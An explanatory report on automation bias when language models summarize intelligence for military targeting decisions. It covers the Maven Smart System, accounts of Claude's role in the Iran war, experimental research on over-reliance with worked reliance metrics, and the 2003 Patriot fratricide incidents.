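# Automation bias when language models summarize intelligence for lethal decisions

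## Where language models enter the decision to strike

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking the evidence. Researchers have studied it mainly in cockpits, control rooms and hospitals, where the aid sounds an alarm or recommends an action. In the mid-2020s, language models, a different kind of aid, reached the people who decide whom and what armed forces strike. These are AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and generate text. Military staff use them to condense intelligence reports, translate documents and answer questions about files too long to read. US intelligence and defense agencies have used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

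An officer who reads a model's summary sees what the model selected, in the model's wording. The underlying reports may be a click away, on another network, or in a language the officer does not read. Whether the officer consults them depends partly on where in the process the summary appears and who else is responsible for checking it.

### The targeting cycle

Militaries call the route from a possible target to a strike and its aftermath the targeting cycle. Versions differ between countries and commands. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* gives the sequence for US Central Command, the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East, following the journalist Shashank Joshi of The Economist:

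1. A commander asks for targeting options in a given scenario.
2. The intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources. It also draws up "no-strike" lists of buildings such as schools.
3. A specialist called a weaponeer matches targets with the munitions available.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the various strikes.
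5. The planning directorate turns the database into a war plan.
6. The operations staff write the orders that send particular units against particular targets.

After the strike, analysts assess the damage, and what they find feeds the next round.

Target vetting, the check of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate, is part of step 2. American doctrine separates it from validation, which determines whether a strike would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law. People at later steps all work from the vetted file. The weaponeer calculates blast effects for the building described in the file, and the lawyer weighs the consequences of hitting it. If the file wrongly lists a school as a barracks, both can do their jobs well and the missile will still hit a school.

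The Defense Intelligence Agency passes target data to Central Command, whose officers must check it, according to a New York Times (2026) report on the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. If the data is old, intelligence officers should update it with satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The two agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional commands for this work. The newspaper noted that the verification sometimes does not happen in the opening days of a war.

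Some targets, such as a mobile missile launcher, appear and disappear within an hour. Staff then run the same steps in minutes and vet the target in whatever time is left.

### What the law asks of the person who decides

The law of war places three duties on those who plan or decide an attack. The standard wording is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but both accept the core of these duties as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

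Distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require constant care to spare civilians. An attacker must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. Precautions also require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and this is the rule that matters most for intelligence summaries.

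"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, and the law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. If a language model can search ten thousand reports in a minute, more verification becomes feasible, and a commander has less excuse for skipping it. But the model can also lengthen the list of targets that need verifying. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the windows in which operators review intelligence on a target are now "exceedingly small", and that mistakes will follow.

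### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information and may recommend an action, while a person decides. The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that searches an area for radars and attacks one by itself fits this definition. A program that lists suspected radars for an officer to approve or reject is a decision-support system, even if the officer approves every entry.

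So the classification depends on whether a human makes the decision, regardless of the quality of that decision. This matters in practice because the best-known restrictions apply to autonomy. Anthropic's contract terms for the Pentagon prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the same terms permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence. Using a model to summarize intercepts for a targeting officer would have been well within those terms.

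### Four uses of a language model

A language model generates text one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it computes how probable each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, and selects one. Developers train models to stay close to a source when a user supplies one, and the models usually do, but the procedure does not confine the output to what the source contains. Faithfulness, the degree to which a summary or translation matches the content of its source, must therefore be measured for each model and each kind of document.

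The table places four common uses on the cycle above. The placement is an inference from who needs each kind of text.

| Use | What happens | Place in the targeting cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | The model receives one or more reports and writes a shorter text in new words, which means choosing what to leave out | Step 2, when analysts build the file on a target; again at step 4 and at approval, if the lawyer or commander reads a digest of that file |
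| Translating | The model writes an English version of a document or an intercepted conversation, as Israel's army has had software do with Arabic | Step 2, often before any analyst has looked at the original |
| Answering a question about a file | Search software picks out passages that seem relevant, and the model composes an answer from them | Step 2, including vetting ("what is the date of the newest image of this building?"); also steps 3 to 5 |
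| Ranking reports | The model scores reports by relevance or urgency, and staff read from the top | Early in step 2, before a target has a file; also after the strike, when damage reports come in |

All four uses fall in step 2, where a mistake can do damage in two ways. It can put a false statement into a target's file, which vetting ought to catch. It can also affect the vetting itself when the analyst who checks the file asks the same model about the same documents, because the check is then no longer independent. For example, a passage that the search software failed to find will be missing from both the summary and the answer to the analyst's question.

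### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System is the flagship American decision-support system for targeting. The fullest public description of it is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. Google worked on the project at first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over as the main contractor.

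Maven combines many data feeds on one map. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that before such tools existed, analysts spent about 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it.

In the Defense Department's public demonstrations, a computer-vision model finds a possible target in satellite or drone images and draws a yellow box around it. When the operator selects the box, the software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons in the area. The operator compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, picks one, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result through surveillance feeds. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that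 this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

None of that requires a language model. Language models come in through another Palantir product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, which CSIS describes from unpublished company documents. Its Maven Threads tool lets users analyze documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can draw on an organization's own information, and Maven Logic lets staff who do not program build functions on top of a language model. The platform also has a policy library, backed by a language model, for deciding which intelligence the United States may share with allies. The first two tools could easily be used to summarize and answer questions. CSIS does not mention translation in its description.

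Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described more ambitious uses to the journalist Katrina Manson for a book on the project. He said language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from the computer-vision models, and can help analysts interpret what an adversary intends and work out possible courses of action. An analyst who uses a model this way gets an interpretation, which is harder to check against a source than a summary is.

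Use of the Maven Smart System has spread quickly. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The war against Iran took place between those dates. In October, the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

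### Twenty people and two thousand

Maven's advocates mostly cite its speed. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or one every 86 seconds, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. In Harper, Stanley puts the campaign's total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

According to an assessment of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which CSIS quotes, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war of 2003. The earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff behind it and a reputation as the most efficient in American history.

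That result is impressive but narrower than the popular version. The corps achieved it in Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. In an exercise, nobody dies if the file is wrong, and the organizers know what is at each location. The comparison also doesn't show what happened to the checking that some of the two thousand presumably did. It provides little evidence about language models, since Palantir announced its partnership to bring Claude to classified networks only in November 2024. CSIS adds that Maven has improved a great deal since those exercises, which may well be true, but the ratio of 20 to 2,000 does not measure the improvement.

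Other estimates are hard to reconcile with this one. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models add a further factor of five, or fiftyfold in total if the two multiply. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a television interview in which Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, claimed a much larger speedup. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Taken literally, this gives the planner a little over 14 seconds for each strike, which is not enough time to open a source report, let alone read one. Other people may vet the targets before or after those four hours, but all the verification the law requires would have to happen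 elsewhere in the process.

All of these numbers measure output. CSIS also asserts that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigor or judgment, but gives no error rates to support this. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate or reduced harm.

### What Claude did in Maven

Claude was the first leading language model on the Pentagon's classified networks. It powered Maven's language features through the early months of the Iran war, according to CSIS, but accounts of what it did there conflict.

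Defense One quotes a Washington Post report that AI tools were helping to "gather intelligence, pick targets, plan bombing missions and assess battle damage." Many readers took this to mean that Claude suggested targets. A local news site, Week in Worcester, quoted a Defense Department logistics programmer who said that the department had integrated a Claude-based system with many core operational decisions.

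The New York Times, however, wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One similarly noted that Maven's data fusion and damage assessment are older than any language model, and cited Joshi as saying that Claude helps coordinate Maven's other modules and AI models. On this reading, Claude was an add-on, a sophisticated interface between the operator and the software that generates targets.

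The narrower account is better sourced. The Times story names Claude, while the Post's sentence refers to "AI tools", which also covers the computer-vision models that mark possible targets. The Times drew on US officials and on people with knowledge of a military investigation into whether AI models were to blame for the Minab strike. Both groups are closer to the targeting staff than a logistics programmer is. But the officials spoke anonymously about preliminary findings and had an interest in how the story came out. O'Connor noted that the Pentagon had not released the investigation by late November. Anthropic cannot settle the matter either, because it cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses its model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

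The two accounts also differ less than they seem to. An intelligence officer who receives a point of interest from a model and finds it convincing will open a file on it, and that file may become a target. Palantir has shown software that goes further by recommending actions. In a 2023 demonstration, an analyst asks an assistant about the battlefield and gets back proposed courses of action. In a March 2026 company blog post, an assistant reads detections from drone sensors and recommends next steps. No public evidence shows Central Command's staff using Claude to nominate targets in this way. But even by the official account, a language model helped determine what intelligence officers looked at before vetting began.

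### Which models the Pentagon uses now

The Pentagon removed Claude from the system during 2026 after Anthropic refused to drop its contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The dispute was still in court in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense in charge of research, said that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved to other models and that the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). An October BBC report, published in Spanish by Prensa Libre as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), found that the department had stopped using Claude.

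Sankar told CBS in October that in its place the department uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run. According to Stan, the users who build an application choose its model. Two officers on the same staff could therefore be reading summaries from different models that make different kinds of mistakes, so what one has learned about when to distrust a summary may not help the other.

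The department also runs a separate, unclassified portal called GenAI.mil, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on August 31, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). One official with access to the portal told Vincent that the team had a standing order to run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The official wanted people to learn the tools. Michael said Maven's users liked recent versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. These comparisons don't measure how often a model's summary departs from the reports behind it.

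## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants instead of checking the evidence. It is one reason an officer who reads an inaccurate summary may not go back to the reports and find the mistake before it does harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes users who rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

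Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that following a machine counts as bias only if contrary evidence was within reach, meaning that someone with the right expertise, making a proper effort, could have recognized that it contradicted the machine. Suppose a summary is wrong, and the only report that contradicts it is on a network the analyst can't open. On this definition, an analyst who follows the summary makes a mistake but does not show automation bias.

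### Errors of commission and omission

A person makes a commission error by following an automated system's wrong advice when evidence against it was available. For example, a model's summary describes a warehouse as a rocket store, but according to a newer report in the same folder, an aid agency has rented the building since March. The analyst reads only the summary and confirms the target.

An omission error is failing to notice or act on a problem because the aid raised no alert. Suppose the targeting software is meant to flag any proposed target near a building on the no-strike list, but it fails to flag a warehouse across the street from a listed clinic. The analyst's map shows the clinic, but the analyst doesn't raise it because the software gave no alert.

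In the first example, the analyst never opened the folder. Jovchevski and colleagues call this weak automation bias and regard it as a form of negligence. In strong automation bias, the analyst reads the report about the aid agency and follows the summary anyway. To answer doubts about whether this happens often, or whether it is just sensible deference to a machine that knows more, Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues. Participants decided whether to cooperate with a stranger after seeing the stranger's record. Among those who judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6 percent cooperated, compared with 44 percent when advice labeled as AI-generated recommended cooperating. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. A trust game is very different from the work of a targeting cell, but the result separates the influence of a machine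 from the influence of advice in general.

### Complacency, aversion, anchoring and obedience

Complacency is checking an aid less often than one should because it has usually been right. For example, an analyst who used to open every source report might open only one in ten after reading three hundred accurate summaries. This is complacency even if the unchecked summaries contain no errors.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, is rejecting an algorithm's advice when one would do better to accept it, or would accept it from a person. An analyst who caught the model mistranslating a village's name last week might ignore its correct warning today that two reports give different coordinates for a warehouse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes a real case from 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According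 to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output.

Anchoring is the influence of an initial figure or opinion on later judgment, regardless of its source. Suppose a colleague guesses that forty people work in a warehouse. The analyst studies footage that supports a figure of ten, but writes down twenty-five. If the guess had come from software, anchoring and automation bias would overlap, and some researchers treat anchoring on a machine's output as part of automation bias. The two can be distinguished by asking whether the same figure would have influenced the analyst as much if it had come from a person.

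Finally, staff may follow the machine because a procedure requires it. Suppose a unit's rules require analysts to approve every entry that the software scores above a threshold. The analyst reads the report about the aid agency and believes it, but still approves the warehouse because the rules leave no grounds to refuse. To an outsider this looks like strong automation bias, but the analyst's judgment was sound and the fault lies with whoever wrote the rules. Incentives can have the same effect as rules. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of software that predicts reoffending but preferred to use it because it lowered their own professional risk.

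Jovchevski and colleagues also exclude people who can't reasonably be expected to check because of their workload. This is more debatable, since most researchers count workload and time pressure among the causes of automation bias, and deciding when a heavy workload becomes an impossible one takes judgment. The exclusion is still useful in practice, because an analyst with ten seconds per target needs more time, which training in critical thinking won't provide.

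### The founding experiment

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the experiment that much later work builds on. They wanted to know whether people with an automated aid miss things they would have noticed without one. Skitka describes the design in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. They faced 100 such events over eight trials of about eight minutes each. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding to them. The researchers told them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, while the gauges and the map were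 always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Each time, students could have found the correct response by checking the gauges and the map.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, or 3 percent. Those with the aid missed 2.44, or 41 percent, which is over thirteen times as many. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. The commission figure has no comparison group, because students without the aid received no instructions from it. The omission figures are stronger evidence because both groups had the same events and gauges.

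Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for those without it. They also underestimated the aid. In a questionnaire afterwards, they put its reliability at about 82 percent, when it was really 94. So a person can underrate a machine and still follow it against the evidence, which makes surveys of how much officers trust their software a poor guide to how they use it.

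These were students earning course credit, but trained pilots have also acted on false automated alerts. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a related study in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The experimenters reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire. When the alert system falsely announced a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine, though they wrote afterwards that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also tested airline pilots and found that they were likely to "remember" confirming signs that were never there. An officer could make the same mistake when an investigator asks what they checked before a strike.

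### Where attention goes

Skitka's group thought people made these errors mainly because they saved effort by relying on the machine's cue instead of searching themselves. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed research on complacency and automation bias, two topics that had mostly been studied separately, and proposed that attention links them.

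Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one. A student who has to steer with a joystick while a machine seems to be monitoring a gauge attends to the steering. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the student learns that neglecting the gauge does no harm and checks it even less. When the machine fails, the student may not look at the gauge, or may look without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey noted that there was little evidence on why some people look at contrary information and still follow the machine. These people may give the information too little weight, or they may barely process it. If they barely process it, showing analysts the source report next to the summary would not be enough, because they could look at the report without taking it in.

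They also found that the bias tends to be stronger when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports analysis. By that measure, a summary should be safer than the ranked list of weapons that the Maven Smart System offers. But a summary can imply an action without recommending one, as when "The building is a command post" makes a strike the obvious choice for a targeting officer.

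### Why a more reliable aid can let more errors through

Kahn and colleagues cite a review by the medical informatics researchers Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people consistently made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. The attention account predicts this, because people learn to check a machine by seeing it fail, and they rarely see a highly accurate one fail.

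Making an aid more accurate can increase the number of errors its user misses. In a hypothetical example, an aid errs in 10 of 100 cases, and its wary user catches 9 of the errors. A new version errs in only 4 of 100 cases, but because the user now seldom sees a mistake, they check little and catch only 1. The user therefore misses 3 errors, up from 1 with the old version.

As an aid becomes more reliable, the total number of errors that people miss probably falls in many settings, even as the share they miss rises. If an aid errs once in 100 cases, people can miss at most one error in those cases. But the remaining errors may be harder to notice. Kahn and colleagues point out that current AI's errors are often plausible falsehoods rather than obvious failures.

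### Workload, time pressure and accountability

Competing tasks encourage complacency, but Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias when people had a single task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram. One likely reason, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) mention in *Stuck on Suggestions*, is that some output is laborious to verify. This applies strongly to summaries, because checking one thoroughly means reading the source documents, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

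The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimates. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The limit did not make the experts more likely to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one, but it did make them rely more on the AI, so when they went wrong, their errors were larger. Of two earlier studies they cite, one found more reliance on automation under time pressure and the other found less. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that accurate AI answers offset some of the accuracy people lose by hurrying, while faulty answers lowered accuracy with or without time pressure. Time pressure therefore seems to increase the importance of the AI's accuracy more consistently than it increases the rate of automation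 bias.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers told some of their pilots that they would have to answer for their performance, but this made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever they had been told, double-checked more and made fewer errors. That comparison was made after the fact, however, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Money and feedback had a larger effect in one of Shaw and Nave's experiments, which had 450 participants. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, a 20-cent bonus combined with immediate notice of whether each answer was right raised the rejection of faulty advice from 20 to 42 percent. The experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the increase. If it was the feedback, targeting staff are at a disadvantage, because they may learn weeks later,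 or never, what was in a building that was struck.

A second person is a common safeguard, and Skitka tested it with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. The pairs made as many omission and commission errors as the students working alone. Ordering students to verify every instruction didn't help, and neither did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining the two types of error beforehand cut commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but didn't change omission errors.

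### Counting the bias in 100 cases

To measure automation bias, a researcher has to know the correct answer in each case and what the person would have decided without the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick estimated the unaided decision by having a separate group work without the aid. The other usual method is to ask each participant for an answer, show them the advice, and ask again.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out what can be learned from the second method, following earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues. If the person and the aid agree from the start, the case reveals nothing about reliance, because nobody can tell whether the aid had any influence. Only disagreements count. When the person was right and the aid wrong, switching to the aid's answer is over-reliance. When the person was wrong and the aid right, refusing to switch is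 under-reliance. Each type of disagreement has its own rate, for which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives the formulas. In words:

- Relative self-reliance = right answers kept against wrong advice ÷ all cases where the person was right and the aid wrong
- Relative AI reliance = wrong answers corrected by right advice ÷ all cases where the person was wrong and the aid right

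A perfect user scores 1 on both. Automation bias lowers only relative self-reliance.

Suppose an analyst must judge whether each of 100 buildings is in military use. Without an aid, the analyst gets 80 right. When the analyst would have been right alone but the aid is wrong, they follow it 40 percent of the time, so their relative self-reliance is 0.6. When they would have been wrong alone but the aid is right, they follow it 70 percent of the time. The table compares an aid that is right 95 percent of the time with one that is right 60 percent of the time, assuming that each aid has the same error rate on the buildings the analyst would get right alone as on those they would get wrong.

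| Analyst alone | Aid | Cases, 95% aid | Final answer right | Cases, 60% aid | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 76 | 76 | 48 | 48 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 2.4 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Wrong | Right | 19 | 13.3 | 12 | 8.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 91.7 | 100 | 75.6 |

With the better aid, the analyst loses 1.6 right answers by following wrong advice and gains 13.3 by following right advice, so the score rises from 80 to 91.7. With the worse aid, the analyst loses 12.8 and gains only 8.4, so the score falls to 75.6. The analyst is equally prone to automation bias in both columns. With these habits, the aid stops helping when its accuracy drops below about 70 percent, the point at which 0.4 × 80 × the aid's error rate equals 0.7 × 20 × its accuracy. The assumption about where the errors fall matters little here, because the worse aid's total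 stays between 72 and 78 however its mistakes are distributed.

Simpler measures can mislead. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the switch fraction, which is how often people change their answer to match the advice. In the example, the analyst switches in 65 percent of disagreements with the good aid and 48 percent with the bad one, so a supervisor who watched only that number would worry about the good aid instead of the bad one. An overall score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2 to 4 percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7 percent of the time with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference well within chance.

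Published rates also depend on what the researchers divide by. Rosbach and colleagues report automation bias of 7 percent. They divide the 38 correct estimates that were overturned by all 560 estimates the experts made with the AI. The same calculation gives the analyst with the good aid a rate of 1.6 percent, although that analyst followed 40 percent of the wrong advice that could have misled them.

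For estimates of a quantity, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the distance a person moves toward the advice divided by the distance between the advice and their first estimate. An analyst who estimates that a building holds 10 people, sees the software's figure of 40 and settles on 25 has a weight of 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway is generally rational if the advice is honest and independent, and that people typically move only about 30 percent of the way.

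In the 100-case example, an analyst who accepted everything the good aid said would score 95 rather than 91.7, so the analyst in the example may rely on it too little. With the good aid, accepting everything is the right policy for people who can't tell good advice from bad. But the same policy would score 60 with the worse aid, and the analyst may have no way of knowing which aid they have. A figure like 95 percent is an average over the cases on which someone tested the system. Accuracy can fall to 60 percent on reports from a new region, with different slang and different kinds of buildings, without any change on the screen.

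By then, a long run of good advice may have made the analyst more likely to accept wrong advice. If the analyst now accepts it 80 percent of the time instead of 40, the score on the unfamiliar cases drops to 62.8, barely better than the aid alone. People can have trouble adjusting even when the aid's errors follow a pattern. Von Felten and colleagues gave 46 people a diagnostic aid in two versions, one balanced and the other trained on data with far too many cases of dengue fever. Participants got better over time at judging when to rely on the balanced version, but the skewed version disrupted that learning.

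Armed forces seldom have the data for such a calculation. Few would record what an analyst would have concluded without the summary, and they may never learn the truth about a building. The experiments may also understate the problem, because participants who must answer before they see the advice have already looked at the evidence and formed a view. An officer who begins with the model's summary has no earlier answer to defend, and may never consider a possibility that the summary left out.

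## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot radar. Inquiries established much of what the operators saw and what other information they could have consulted. Both are needed to distinguish automation bias from other mistakes.

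A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a control station. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and software classifies each one, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. In semi-automatic mode, the battery fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In Iraq, the Patriot batteries' task was to intercept short-range ballistic missiles. They had no role in defending against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

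### The Tornado

In the early hours of March 23, local time, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes what the RAF board of inquiry found about the second aircraft:

1. The pilot began the descent toward the base.
2. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a new symbol on their display. It meant that an anti-radiation missile was coming straight at them.
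3. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. No answer came.
4. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired.
5. The interceptor hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The software classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types used worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The criteria also included the lack of an IFF reply. The crew may have seen the missing reply as separate evidence, but the software had already used it in the classification.

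A reply in Mode 4, an encrypted IFF mode, would have prevented both the classification and the launch. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's had a fault. Ground crew had tested the aircraft's equipment before the flight, yet the board found no firm evidence that it answered any signal during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The airmen had procedures for flying with a broken IFF but no way of knowing that theirs had failed.

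Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, could have served as a backup, but the battery had not loaded the codes. The board counted this as a contributory factor. It may have mattered less than the other factors, since a power failure could have stopped the Mode 1 reply too.

In the minute they had, the crew could have waited. The Tornado's flight path was changing, and the system would probably have reclassified it. They could also have asked someone with a wider view of the airspace, but their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a nearby battery. Waiting could have killed them if the symbol had been correct, and it went against their training to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

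US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder. The British board listed eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side, including the rules of engagement.

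### The F-16

On March 24, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one, the Associated Press reported. The battery in Kuwait had earlier fired to protect itself from this kind of missile.

The radar lock was real, but the pilot had mistaken the Patriot for an enemy missile system. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the analyst Benjamin Lambeth as saying that Patriots had locked on to many allied aircraft, whose crews had to maneuver hard and make frantic radio calls to get the batteries to stop.

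### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), they had batteries put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the Army's study of its operators after the war.

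The new arrangement failed on April 2, as two Navy F/A-18s flew back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes what happened, based on Central Command's summary of its inquiry. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and notified a command center, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also identified a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". Two Patriot missiles launched, killing the jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

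The summary did not explain how operators could confuse a jet with a much faster missile. Hawley says the system had displayed a false track caused by electromagnetic interference. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), when Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile trajectories, or "ghost tracks". If this is right, the interceptor flew toward a missile that did not exist, switched on its own seeker and found White's jet. The second battery's report would not have confirmed that there was a missile, because the ghost track came from two radars watching the same aircraft.

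Accounts of the launch order differ. The Post wrote that the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's account, the center's tactical director said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The director either did not know this or forgot it in the moment. The inquiry's wording fits Hawley's version better. NBC News Clone's republished news report *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* quotes the inquiry as finding that the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", and that staff violated the procedures for obtaining that status.

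An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, arguing there had been enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this argument hindsight. Central Command eventually said no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole war. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight clear successes and one probable success. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or roughly 4,500 for each of those missiles (the board gave the ratio as 4,000 to 1). With about 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could lead to shootdowns.

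Hawley counts 11 engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. The system misclassified very few of the aircraft it detected, but real missiles were so rare that nearly one in five of its engagements was a mistake.

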